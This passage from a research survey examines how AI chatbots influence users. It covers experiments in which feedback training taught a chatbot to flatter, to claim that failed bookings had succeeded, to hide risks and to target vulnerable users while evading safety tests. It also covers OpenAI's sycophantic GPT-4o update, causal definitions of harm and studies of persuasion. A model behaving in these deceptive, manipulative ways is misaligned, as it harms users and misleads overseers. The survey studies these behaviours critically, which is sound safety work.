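The comparison provides counterexamples but does not prove that every objective must fail. A ninth objective might do better, and one that fails with Bob may work well where a person's earlier and later preferences mostly agree. The model also cannot directly express a preference about one's own preferences, such as Bob's wish not to become a conspiracy theorist, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this matters for judging legitimacy. But better data about Bob would not remove the difficulty, because they already assume that the developer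 knows exactly what he wants in each state and how he changes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on the model and similarly concludes that the aim of alignment is underdetermined without some assumption about which of a person's changing preferences count.

### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs-ups

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a chatbot on user approval teaches it harmful strategies in practice. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the paper's tests before the new training. A language model, in most settings another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.

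From each batch of 160 conversations, the team treated the 10 with the highest ratings as thumbs-ups and the 10 with the lowest as thumbs-downs. They trained the chatbot on these with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of comparisons. The new version then held new conversations, and the team repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. About 128,000 different openings, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covered four settings:

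- In *therapy-talk*, users described a problem such as gambling or drinking and wanted approval for it. The chatbot came to encourage them. It praised one pharmacist's plan to sell medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets.
- In *booking-assistance*, the booking tool always failed, and users could not see the error. The chatbot came to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.
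- In *action-advice*, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. Those who did so had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot came to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead.
- In *political-questions*, the chatbot came to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Similar ones emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

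At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. The team then changed therapy-talk so that only 2% of them did. Notes about each user, like those in a chatbot's memory, described that 2% as gullible or dependent and the rest as independent. The trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

The chatbot also learned to single out users who rewarded harmful advice when the notes didn't describe them as gullible. In one variation, the only clue was that these users, half of the total, had red as their favourite colour. The chatbot learned to give them harmful advice faster than when the notes described them as gullible. In another variation, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and in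 20% of conversations with the others.

The colour result supports the explanation that the behaviour was selected without being planned, since a liking for red predicted the rating but gave no other reason to treat someone differently. The team also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often was also willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. But the instructions strongly prompted it to state motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

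Williams and colleagues call the result *feedback gaming*, meaning that the chatbot exploited flaws in how people rate, and distinguish it from lasting changes in people's preferences. In therapy-talk and political-questions, most conversations ended after one reply, and the users had wanted approval from the start. Booking-assistance and action-advice are clearer cases of rewarded influence, because a user's false belief or changed decision raised the rating. None of the settings resembles Bob's conversion. The team tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was too unstable to make harm much more common than in short ones, so the prediction about systems that plan far ahead remains untested in this work.

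### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed examples from standard safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, even when safety data made up 75% of the mix. It did improve scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. Even without this remedy, a chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on those tests as the original model, which made the targeting hard to detect.

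They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. Filtering often reduced harm, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, yet the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In booking-assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter missed this even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the errors.

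### How realistic were the users?

Williams and colleagues concede that some of their set-up is unrealistic. In it, booking tools fail every time, and people who try something dangerous reliably enjoy it. The team also had to derive the simulated users' thumbs-ups from numerical ratings, because language models were so bad at giving them occasionally.

They argue in their defence that only a few real users need to behave this way, since the chatbot learned to identify the 2% who did. This is a good answer if real vulnerable users reveal themselves, but their cues may be weaker than those in the experiment. When the team removed the notes and made the messages hard to tell apart, the chatbot struggled to distinguish the groups after one message but succeeded after two. Simulated users also write differently from people. Seshadri and colleagues found that, in retail tasks, simulated users used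 polite phrases such as "please" or "thank you" in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for human participants. Cues that a model learns from simulated users may not carry over to real ones.

The experiment shows that an ordinary training method can find and target exploitable raters. It does not estimate how many such raters exist or how often a deployed chatbot would find them.

### Larger models and different methods

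Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, extended the experiment to 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used three of the four settings, leaving out booking-assistance, and made half the users in each exploitable. A separate model scored how strongly each answer showed the harmful behaviour, and they compared the scores for exploitable users with those for other users.

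Larger models exploited users less in therapy-talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in action-advice and political-questions (0.81 and 0.72). To find out why, the team made action-advice more like therapy-talk in stages. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to stop larger models from exploiting users more than smaller ones did. The correlation approached that of therapy-talk only after the team also described the users' vulnerability openly and removed differences in how the two groups of users wrote. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting a validation-seeking tone.

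Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited users in therapy-talk about as much as the smallest chat models did, so the protection there came from safety training, not size. This fits how selection works, since training cannot make an answer more common if the model never writes it. The way answers are selected matters too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same message, whereas Williams and colleagues picked the extremes from 160 conversations, which made a rare harmful answer more likely to enter the training data. However, a model that behaved well at first could still change. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no sign of exploitation for the first half of training, but then became more exploitative than the two smallest models in its family.

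These results confirm that the effect occurs in more than one model and with more than one training method, but the users were again simulated. A model predicted their satisfaction, and its predictions agreed poorly with those of a second model given the same task.

Meta trained chatbots on heart reactions from real users. Han and colleagues report that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Their reward model for hearts sometimes penalised appropriate refusals and was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. The chatbots trained on it asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In the simulations by Eshuijs and colleagues, asking a question raised the reward in both advice settings. The two signals differ, but the contrast shows how much the choice of signal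 can matter.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbot characters to be more engaging on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, and one raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4%. The main reward came from trained annotators because user data were noisy. The team used predicted thumbs-ups only to select training examples, and they say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question. Neither Meta study reports whether users' beliefs or preferences changed. Measuring those changes requires experiments with human participants, such as the one by Cheng and colleagues.

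### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

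According to the fuller account OpenAI published on 2 May, it had introduced the new signal from user ratings alongside other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early view was that each may have contributed to the shift once they were combined, and that user feedback had probably amplified it because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

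User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and results on the standard test sets generally looked good. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company gave the positive signals from users more weight than its expert testers' misgivings, and later called the release the wrong decision. Because user approval served as both a training signal and a release check, the check could miss the fault that training had encouraged.

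In this episode, OpenAI added user ratings to its training and the resulting model was more sycophantic, yet users in the trial responded well to it. The episode does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model that had every change except the ratings. Some of it may have come from earlier stages of training, though the evidence is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in models before any training on feedback and another that did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. OpenAI's account also contains no measurements of what users believed or did afterwards, so it does not show whether the model influenced them.

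In its first statement, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should help with flattery that people soon tire of, just as planning further ahead removes the incentive for clickbait. It would not help where the influence lasts, as it does with Bob.

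## When an AI's advice counts as a cause of harm

The woman who quarrelled with her brother made her own decision after the assistant answered her and before she became depressed, and someone else might have given her the same advice. Whether the answer caused her depression, and whether it harmed her if it did, both depend on what would have happened if the assistant had answered differently. Causal models are a way to work this out.

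### A causal model of the quarrel

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about *actual causation*, such as "this man's smoking caused his cancer". A trial that compares two versions of a chatbot supports a general claim, but whether one answer caused one woman's depression is a question of actual causation.

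A causal model consists of variables and equations that show how some variables determine others. Four variables are enough for the quarrel, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

- A: the assistant blames the brother.
- B: the woman believes that he is to blame.
- C: she breaks off contact.
- D: she is depressed five months later.

The simplest equations are B = A, C = B and D = C. To find out what would have happened without the advice, we set A to 0 and leave the other equations unchanged, which makes B, C and D all 0. The advice is therefore a *but-for cause*, an event without which the outcome would not have happened. An outcome can have several but-for causes, and her decision to break off contact is another.

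Some studies of AI use a test for causation that courts also use. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025), for example, counts an AI as the cause of a decision if the decision would have been different without it. One of its examples is a clinician who misses a cancer when using AI to read an image but would have found it without the AI.

### A friend who would have said the same

Suppose the woman has a friend who also thinks the brother is at fault, and who will tell her so unless the assistant does first. The model needs a new variable, F, which is 1 if the friend tells her the brother is at fault. Then F = 1 − A, and B is now 1 if either A or F is 1.

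In the actual case, the assistant blamed the brother and the friend kept quiet. If we set A to 0, the friend speaks up, and the woman still breaks off contact and becomes depressed. The assistant's answer now fails the but-for test, even though it convinced her.

Philosophers call this preemption. In Halpern's version, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Suzy's throw clearly broke the bottle, even though Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

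Halpern's definition, a revision of one published with Judea Pearl in 2001, deals with such cases. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. If we change the event while holding some set of other variables at their actual values, the outcome no longer happens. The set may be empty, which gives the ordinary but-for test.
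3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. If dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing does not count as the cause.

In the quarrel example, we hold F at its actual value of 0, because the friend was silent, and set A to 0. Nobody then blames the brother, so B, C and D are all 0, and the advice counts as a cause of the depression. The friend's silence does not count as a cause, because the woman would have become depressed even if the friend had joined in.

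Earlier versions of the definition let the other variables take values they never had, and so counted too many things as causes. If a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, those versions count the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival, because it would have been a cause if there had been poison. Allowing only the values that the variables actually had avoids this.

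The test still has a difficulty, because it relies on a situation in which neither the assistant nor the friend blames the brother, even though we assumed the friend would have. Halpern discusses a similar case, in which an assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote. The antidote then counts as a cause of survival, although it only cancelled a danger that it had brought about. Halpern's solution is to disregard situations that are less normal than what actually happened. Applied strictly, this rule could also stop the advice from counting as a cause. But friends often keep such opinions to themselves, so a silent friend does not seem abnormal, and the advice can reasonably still count as a cause.

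### From cause to harm

An event can leave someone worse off than they might have been and still not harm them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a diner who leaves no tip. The waiter would have had more money if the diner had tipped. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, most people would say the diner harmed the waiter, but most would not say so in countries where nobody expects a tip. The causal structure is the same in both places.

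Beckers and colleagues therefore add a *default utility*, a level of well-being that serves as the standard of comparison. An event harms a person if

- the outcome is worse for the person than the default; and
- the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition uses *contrastive causation*, which specifies both what happened and what it is compared with. For example, the AI's decision to blame the brother rather than give balanced advice caused the woman to be depressed rather than well.

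They also define *strict harm*, which adds the requirement that the alternative would not have led to something even worse. Suppose that, without the assistant's answer, the friend would have urged the woman to smash her brother's windows, and she would have ended up with a criminal record as well as estranged from him. If we hold fixed that the friend in fact said nothing, the assistant's answer still harmed her, but it did not strictly harm her, because without it she would have followed the friend's advice and been worse off. The company could therefore argue that the answer was justified.

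She might reply that the assistant could have warned her against the friend's advice as well. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute over a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash, injuring its driver. If the car's only other option was to do nothing, it harmed the driver, but not strictly. If it could also have alerted the driver, who would then have swerved to safety, the harm was strict.

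### Three baselines

The same three authors give a measure of how much harm an event causes. In *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), the harm in a single case is

max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

where u is the utility of the actual outcome, d is the default, and u′ is the utility of the best outcome that an alternative would have caused. Taking the smaller of d and u′ means that nobody is harmed by missing something that was never possible.

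The default can be the utility the woman would have had under some baseline, and there are at least three candidate baselines. Suppose that no friend is waiting to speak, that her life after the break has a utility of 0.3, and that the best available alternative, balanced advice, would have led to 0.9.

| Baseline | What would have happened | Default utility | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced advice | She calls her brother and they make up | 0.9 | 0.6 |
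| No assistant | She stays angry and sees less of him | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A typical friend's advice | The friend takes her side and she breaks off contact anyway | 0.3 | 0 |

The answer, the woman and the outcome are the same in every row, but the verdict ranges from serious harm to none.

A baseline of balanced advice compares the assistant's answer with what a careful developer could have provided, and users may feel entitled to that. But by this demanding standard, an answer that helps someone a little can still count as harmful. A baseline with no assistant measures what the product adds to a person's life, and it resembles the inactive AI that Carroll and colleagues use to define influence. But under this baseline, careless answers count as harmless if they are no worse than no answer, and it becomes harder to apply as people get used to asking an assistant about everything. The typical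 friend seems a fair standard, but friends often flatter. If most of them would have taken the woman's side, an assistant that always does so harms nobody by this standard.

The best baseline seems to depend on the decision being made. A developer training a model is choosing between possible answers, so balanced advice is the natural comparison. A school deciding whether to give its pupils a chatbot needs to know how they would manage without one.

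### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build the baseline in differently. They choose a default action instead of a default utility, and then ask how much better off the person would have been if the system had taken it:

harm = average of max(0, U(default action) − U(actual action))

The average covers everything that might have happened under the default action, given what is known about the case, including its outcome. Because of the max, cases in which the person would have been worse off under the default action count as zero and cannot offset the harm to others.

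Their main example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Out of 1,000 patients, treatment 1 cures 600, and half of the remaining 400 recover on their own, so 800 survive. Treatment 2 also leaves 800 alive, but about 100 of the 200 people it kills would have recovered without treatment, whereas treatment 1 kills nobody. With no treatment as the default action, the expected harm per patient is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

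Richens and colleagues prove that an action's advantage over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. For example, treatment 1 saves 300 people who would have died and harms no one, while treatment 2 saves 400 and harms 100. Both have a net gain of 300, so a system that maximises survival rates them equally. A system that also subtracts a penalty for harm rates treatment 1 higher, as doctors do.

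The penalty can matter even when no treatment is as crude as these. In a model fitted to trial data on the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced harm by 90% and benefit by only 2%.

### Systems that cannot reason counterfactually

Most training uses what Richens and colleagues call a *factual objective*, a score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and what actually happened. User ratings are an example, and so is hindsight feedback if evaluators see only the consequences of the answer the model gave.

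A developer could try to build an aversion to harm into such a score, for instance by adding an extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2. This works for the disease as described. But if conditions change and the two treatments swap effects, so that treatment 1 now kills people, the score will still favour treatment 1. More training under the new conditions will not help, because the fault is in the score.

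Richens and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising the objective can select a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would do less harm and be at least as good for the user overall. The result requires only that the user's utility depends partly on outcomes, not just on the system's action. Maximising an objective that includes their penalty for counterfactual harm never selects a needlessly harmful action.

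Risk aversion is no substitute for harm aversion. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and can multiply it by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. A risk-averse assistant never makes the $10 trade, although the trade can only help Alice. It shrinks or cancels the investment instead, because it treats losses due to the market the same as losses it causes. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant makes the trade.

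The theorem shows that a harmful change in conditions exists for every factual objective, but not that such changes are common. The remedy also requires information that ordinary data cannot supply. Suppose hospital records show that half of untreated patients die and that a fifth of those given treatment 2 die. The treatment harmed nobody if everyone who died after receiving it would have died anyway, but it harmed 20% of treated patients if all of those who died would have lived without it. The records fit both possibilities and everything in between, because no patient is both treated and untreated.

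*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) addresses this problem for a system that gives an expert a shortlist of possible answers, such as diagnoses, from which the expert must choose. The system causes harm when an expert who would have been right alone is wrong with the shortlist. If removing wrong options never makes an expert do worse, harm occurs only when the shortlist leaves out a correct answer that the expert would have found. Developers can then use experts' unaided answers to estimate the harm before anyone uses the system. But no experiment can fully confirm the assumption, and a weaker version that experiments can test gives only upper and lower limits on the harm. It is hard to think of a similar assumption for a chatbot that discusses someone's family, because its answers do much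 more than shorten a list.

### Where the two accounts disagree

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues apply their own measure to the two treatments, taking a cure as the default. They find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. Richens and colleagues put these figures at 0% and 10%.

The figures for treatment 2 differ because of preemption. The treatment kills 200 people in 1,000, about half of whom would otherwise have died of the disease. Beckers and colleagues count all 200 because the treatment killed them, just as Suzy's rock broke the bottle. Richens and colleagues count only those who would otherwise have lived.

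The figures for treatment 1 differ because the baselines differ. Of the 200 people who die after receiving it, 160 would have survived with treatment 2, assuming that patients' responses to the two treatments are independent. Beckers and colleagues count these 160 because they compare a treatment with every alternative. Richens and colleagues object that people normally judge a medicine's harms against no treatment, and by this standard treatment 1 never hurts anyone. Beckers and colleagues answer that with no treatment as the default, a hospital that turned every patient away would harm nobody. But Richens and colleagues don't always use that default. By their measure, a doctor who ignores a guideline to give treatment 1 does harm if following the guideline is the default action.

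They also address the case of the friend who was ready to speak. If the default action is not to blame the brother, the *total harm* of the assistant's answer is zero, because the friend would have stepped in. The *direct harm*, which leaves out the answer's effect on the friend, is positive. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the person who builds the model too much freedom to choose which effects to leave out.

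Richens and colleagues reply that holding events fixed can also give the wrong result. In their counterexample, an officer sees a soldier drowning. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter fires. The officer could not have saved the soldier. But the first sharpshooter did not fire, and if we hold that fixed, a rescue would have worked. By Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer therefore harmed the soldier.

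This same step made the assistant's answer a cause when the friend stayed silent, so anyone who relies on it there needs a reason to reject it here. The direct and total measures avoid the conflict but give two answers. Direct harm is more useful for working out what the assistant did to the woman, and total harm is more useful for predicting whether a different answer would have prevented the harm to her.

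### A person who decides freely

Under the equation C = B, the woman has no choice, but a real person could believe that her brother was to blame and still call him. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) notes that the great majority of work on actual causation assumes that each situation has only one possible result.

*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) drops this assumption, so one equation can allow several outcomes. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) loosens the but-for test so that an outcome depends on an event if the outcome *might* have been different had the event been different. If the woman might have stayed in touch after balanced advice, the break depends on the advice she got, even if she decided freely.

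The loosened test is so broad that it can count even balanced advice as a cause of harm. Suppose the assistant had given balanced advice and she had broken off contact anyway. If she could have reacted either way to either answer, she might have stayed in touch had the assistant blamed her brother, so the break would depend on the balanced advice too. Distinguishing good advice from bad therefore requires probabilities. If 30 in 100 such women break off contact after the blaming answer and 10 in 100 after the balanced one, the blaming answer adds 20 breaks per 100 women, although these figures don't show which women would otherwise have stayed in touch.

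*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found in experiments that participants assigned more causality and blame to a human than to an AI for the same action. Courts have their own rules about how a later person's choice affects causation.

In transcripts of real conversations, Sharma and colleagues accept that Claude led to an action the user regrets only if there is explicit evidence of the link, such as the user writing that an email Claude drafted had backfired. A user mentioning a terrible decision last week is not enough. This rule guards against blaming Claude for unrelated problems in users' lives, but it depends on users' own view of why they acted. It therefore misses people who never noticed that an answer had influenced them and includes people who would have done the same anyway.

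### Many small contributions

Suppose the woman hears from five sources that her brother is at fault: the assistant, a friend, two strangers on a forum and a video. She will break off contact if she hears it from at least three. No single source is a but-for cause, because she would still break off contact after hearing it from the other four. Holding the other sources at their actual values doesn't change this. Under Halpern's definition, any three of the five together are a cause, and each source is only *part of a cause*.

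Halpern makes the same point with two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is. If it takes 50, neither is a cause alone, but the two together are. Halpern suggests that measuring degrees of responsibility and blame may suit such cases better than a yes or no answer.

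For AI systems, it matters whether the contributions come from several companies or from one assistant. If five companies each supply one of the woman's five sources, each can truthfully say that she would have been no better off without its product. Measured this way, the harm from each source is zero, and so is the sum, even though she lost her brother because of the five together. If one assistant told her the same thing in five answers, no single answer made the difference, but the conversation as a whole did.

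Adding up harm across users also ignores how it is distributed. Suppose one chatbot harms 20 of its 1,000 users by 0.5 each, while another harms all 1,000 by 0.01 each. The total is 10 in both cases. The first case resembles the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, whose harmful behaviour was concentrated on a vulnerable 2% of users. Beckers and colleagues propose adding a penalty whenever the average harm in a group exceeds the overall average by a set amount. However, someone has to list the groups in advance, and few people would think to include one defined by a seemingly irrelevant trait, such as having red as a favourite colour.

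### Advice that changes a person's standards

So far the woman's values have stayed the same. Suppose instead that the assistant persuades her that family ties don't matter, and she ends up content without her brother. This life has a utility of 0.3 by her old values and 0.9 by her new ones. If the default is 0.6 on both scales, the assistant harmed her according to her old values but not her new ones.

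Both accounts of harm take a utility function as given. Beckers and colleagues usually use the person's own, though they allow exceptions, such as using a parent's to judge whether refusing a child ice cream does harm. Using the person's own function does not settle which of her standards to apply, and Carroll and colleagues found the same normative ambiguity with Bob. Requiring both standards to agree would settle the original case, since she would regard her depression as bad by either, but it would not settle this one.

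If an assistant changed a user's values by making false claims about her family, her old values seem the better guide. A causal model can include those claims and trace their effects, but whether they make her new values less trustworthy is a moral question.

### Choosing the variables

Whether an action counts as a cause can even depend on which variables the model includes. Halpern describes an engineer who switches a train from the left-hand track to the right-hand one, shortly before the two tracks rejoin. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival if the model has one variable for which track the train takes, but it is a cause if each track has its own variable, because we can then hold fixed the fact that the train did not take the left-hand track. Judgements about what is normal can reverse this result, so that flipping the switch is again not a cause.

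The verdict follows by calculation from the variables, the equations, the utilities and the default, so anyone who disputes it has to dispute one of these. Beckers and colleagues imagine a patient who dies because an AI system missed an operable brain tumour. The family says a human would probably have found it. The hospital says the system is more accurate than humans overall, and that the fair comparison is with other outcomes the same policy could have produced. The two sides may agree on every fact about the scan and still disagree about the default.

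Developers who penalise harm in training have to settle such disputes before training begins. The answer that blamed the brother receives no penalty if they use a typical friend's advice as the baseline, but the largest penalty of the three if they use balanced advice.

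## How far and how long AI changes what people believe

Nobody can observe what the woman would have thought of her brother if the assistant had answered differently. Persuasion experiments avoid this problem by comparing groups of people. Researchers have learned a good deal from them about how far AI can shift beliefs, but much less about how long the shift lasts.

### What a persuasion experiment measures

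In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as one supporting a proposed policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to one of two groups. One group talks to an AI that argues for the statement, and the control group talks to an AI about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. If agreement averages 62 in the first group and 50 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 12 points. This is an average, so it could mean that everyone moved by 12 points or that a quarter moved by 48 and the rest not at all.

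According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), nearly all experiments measured opinions straight after the conversation. That is about as soon as a user would give a thumbs-up, and a large effect at that point may disappear within days or last a year. Delayed harm depends on how long the effect lasts, which researchers can find out only by contacting the same people again. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early test that did so, using the model's voice mode with more than 3,800 people. Conversations with the AI shifted their party preferences 65% as much as conversations with humans did, and a week later the AI's effect was only 0.8%.

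### AI against expert persuaders

Newer models are far more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each conversation was about one of ten British policy proposals and lasted a median of 14 minutes. The participant's partner was either a person or one of several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and nobody told the participant which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. The human persuaders came from these groups:

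| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the proposals. For the coaching, 43 of them spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. AI still beat every group, by 4.1 to 8.2 points.

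The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the team held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

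In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional canvassers or a control AI, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

### Months after the conversation

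In September 2026 the team contacted all the participants again. The median gap was 10 months for the first two experiments, 5 months for the third and 4.5 months for the donation experiment. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the proposals once more:

| Persuader | Effect straight after | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
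| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI's effect had shrunk to about a seventh of its original size, though the remaining share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 26%. The humans' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The donation effect did not measurably last. When participants received a new £1 about 4.5 months after their conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The difference between the two was 1.4 pence in the AI's favour, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0 pence.

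Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues registered the main experiments in advance but not the follow-up, and about a third of the participants in the policy experiments did not return for it. But return rates were similar for people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human, and the AI's lead remained after corrections for dropout. The follow-up also counters an old objection to such experiments, that participants tell researchers what they want to hear, because people are unlikely to keep that up for ten months.

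A remaining effect of 1.9 points is easy to miss. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study comparing two groups' averages would need about 60 people per group to detect an effect of 12.9 points and about 2,800 per group to detect one of 1.9 points.

### A study in which the effect seemed to grow

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report the opposite pattern. They had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four scenarios, the chatbot tried to change the rating, pushing it down if it was above 5 and up if it was below. For the other four, a second chatbot talked about neutral topics, such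 as cats and dogs. Participants rated each scenario again right after its conversation, and 47 of them rated the scenarios once more about two weeks later.

The main outcome was a persuasion index, the change in a rating divided by the original rating. It was positive when the rating moved in the direction the chatbot argued for.

| Conversation | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Moral chatbot | 0.087 | 0.158 |
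| Control chatbot | −0.020 | 0.030 |
| Difference | 0.107 | 0.128 |

The index for the moral chatbot nearly doubled, but the control index rose too, so the difference between them grew by only a fifth. The ratings themselves did not change significantly between the second and third measurements.

The index also scores the two conditions differently. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one next time, whatever happens in between (regression to the mean). The moral chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, so the index counted this drift as persuasion. In the control condition, it counted rises as positive and falls as negative, so drift in the two directions tended to cancel out.

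Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at control scenarios that participants had first rated above 5. These ratings held steady during the session but fell significantly over the next two weeks, while the ratings that the moral chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this stability as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed, so by this comparison the chatbot's effect shrank.

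The small sample adds to the uncertainty, since only 26 people contributed to the comparison across all three measurements that included stricter judgements. The team also removed two outliers more than two standard deviations from the average, although a group of 53 would normally contain two or three such people by chance. The difference at two weeks was only just significant (p = 0.043), so the exclusions could matter. A similar index for how severely the wrongdoer should be punished showed an effect straight after the conversation but none two weeks later. The study is good evidence that a short conversation can change a moral rating, but it gives little reason to think the effect grows.

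### A month after a political conversation

Two large experiments from 2025 fall between these follow-ups in length. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They contacted participants in the first of their three studies again after a month. Some of these participants had only read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o, which makes it possible to see what the conversation added. The supplement by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gives these effects, in points:

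| What participants did | Straight after | After a month | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to GPT-4o about one of ten issues | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
| Talked to GPT-4o about an issue from a wider set | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |
| Read a message by GPT-4o | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |

Immediately afterwards, a conversation with the AI about one of the ten issues was almost three points more persuasive than the message. A month later, the gap had shrunk to 0.17 points.

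If 36% of an effect remained after one month and it kept shrinking at the same rate, less than 0.01% would remain after ten months. In the 2026 experiments, about 14% of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. This suggests that most of the change fades within weeks and a small remainder fades much more slowly. This inference is rough because the experiments used different models and issues.

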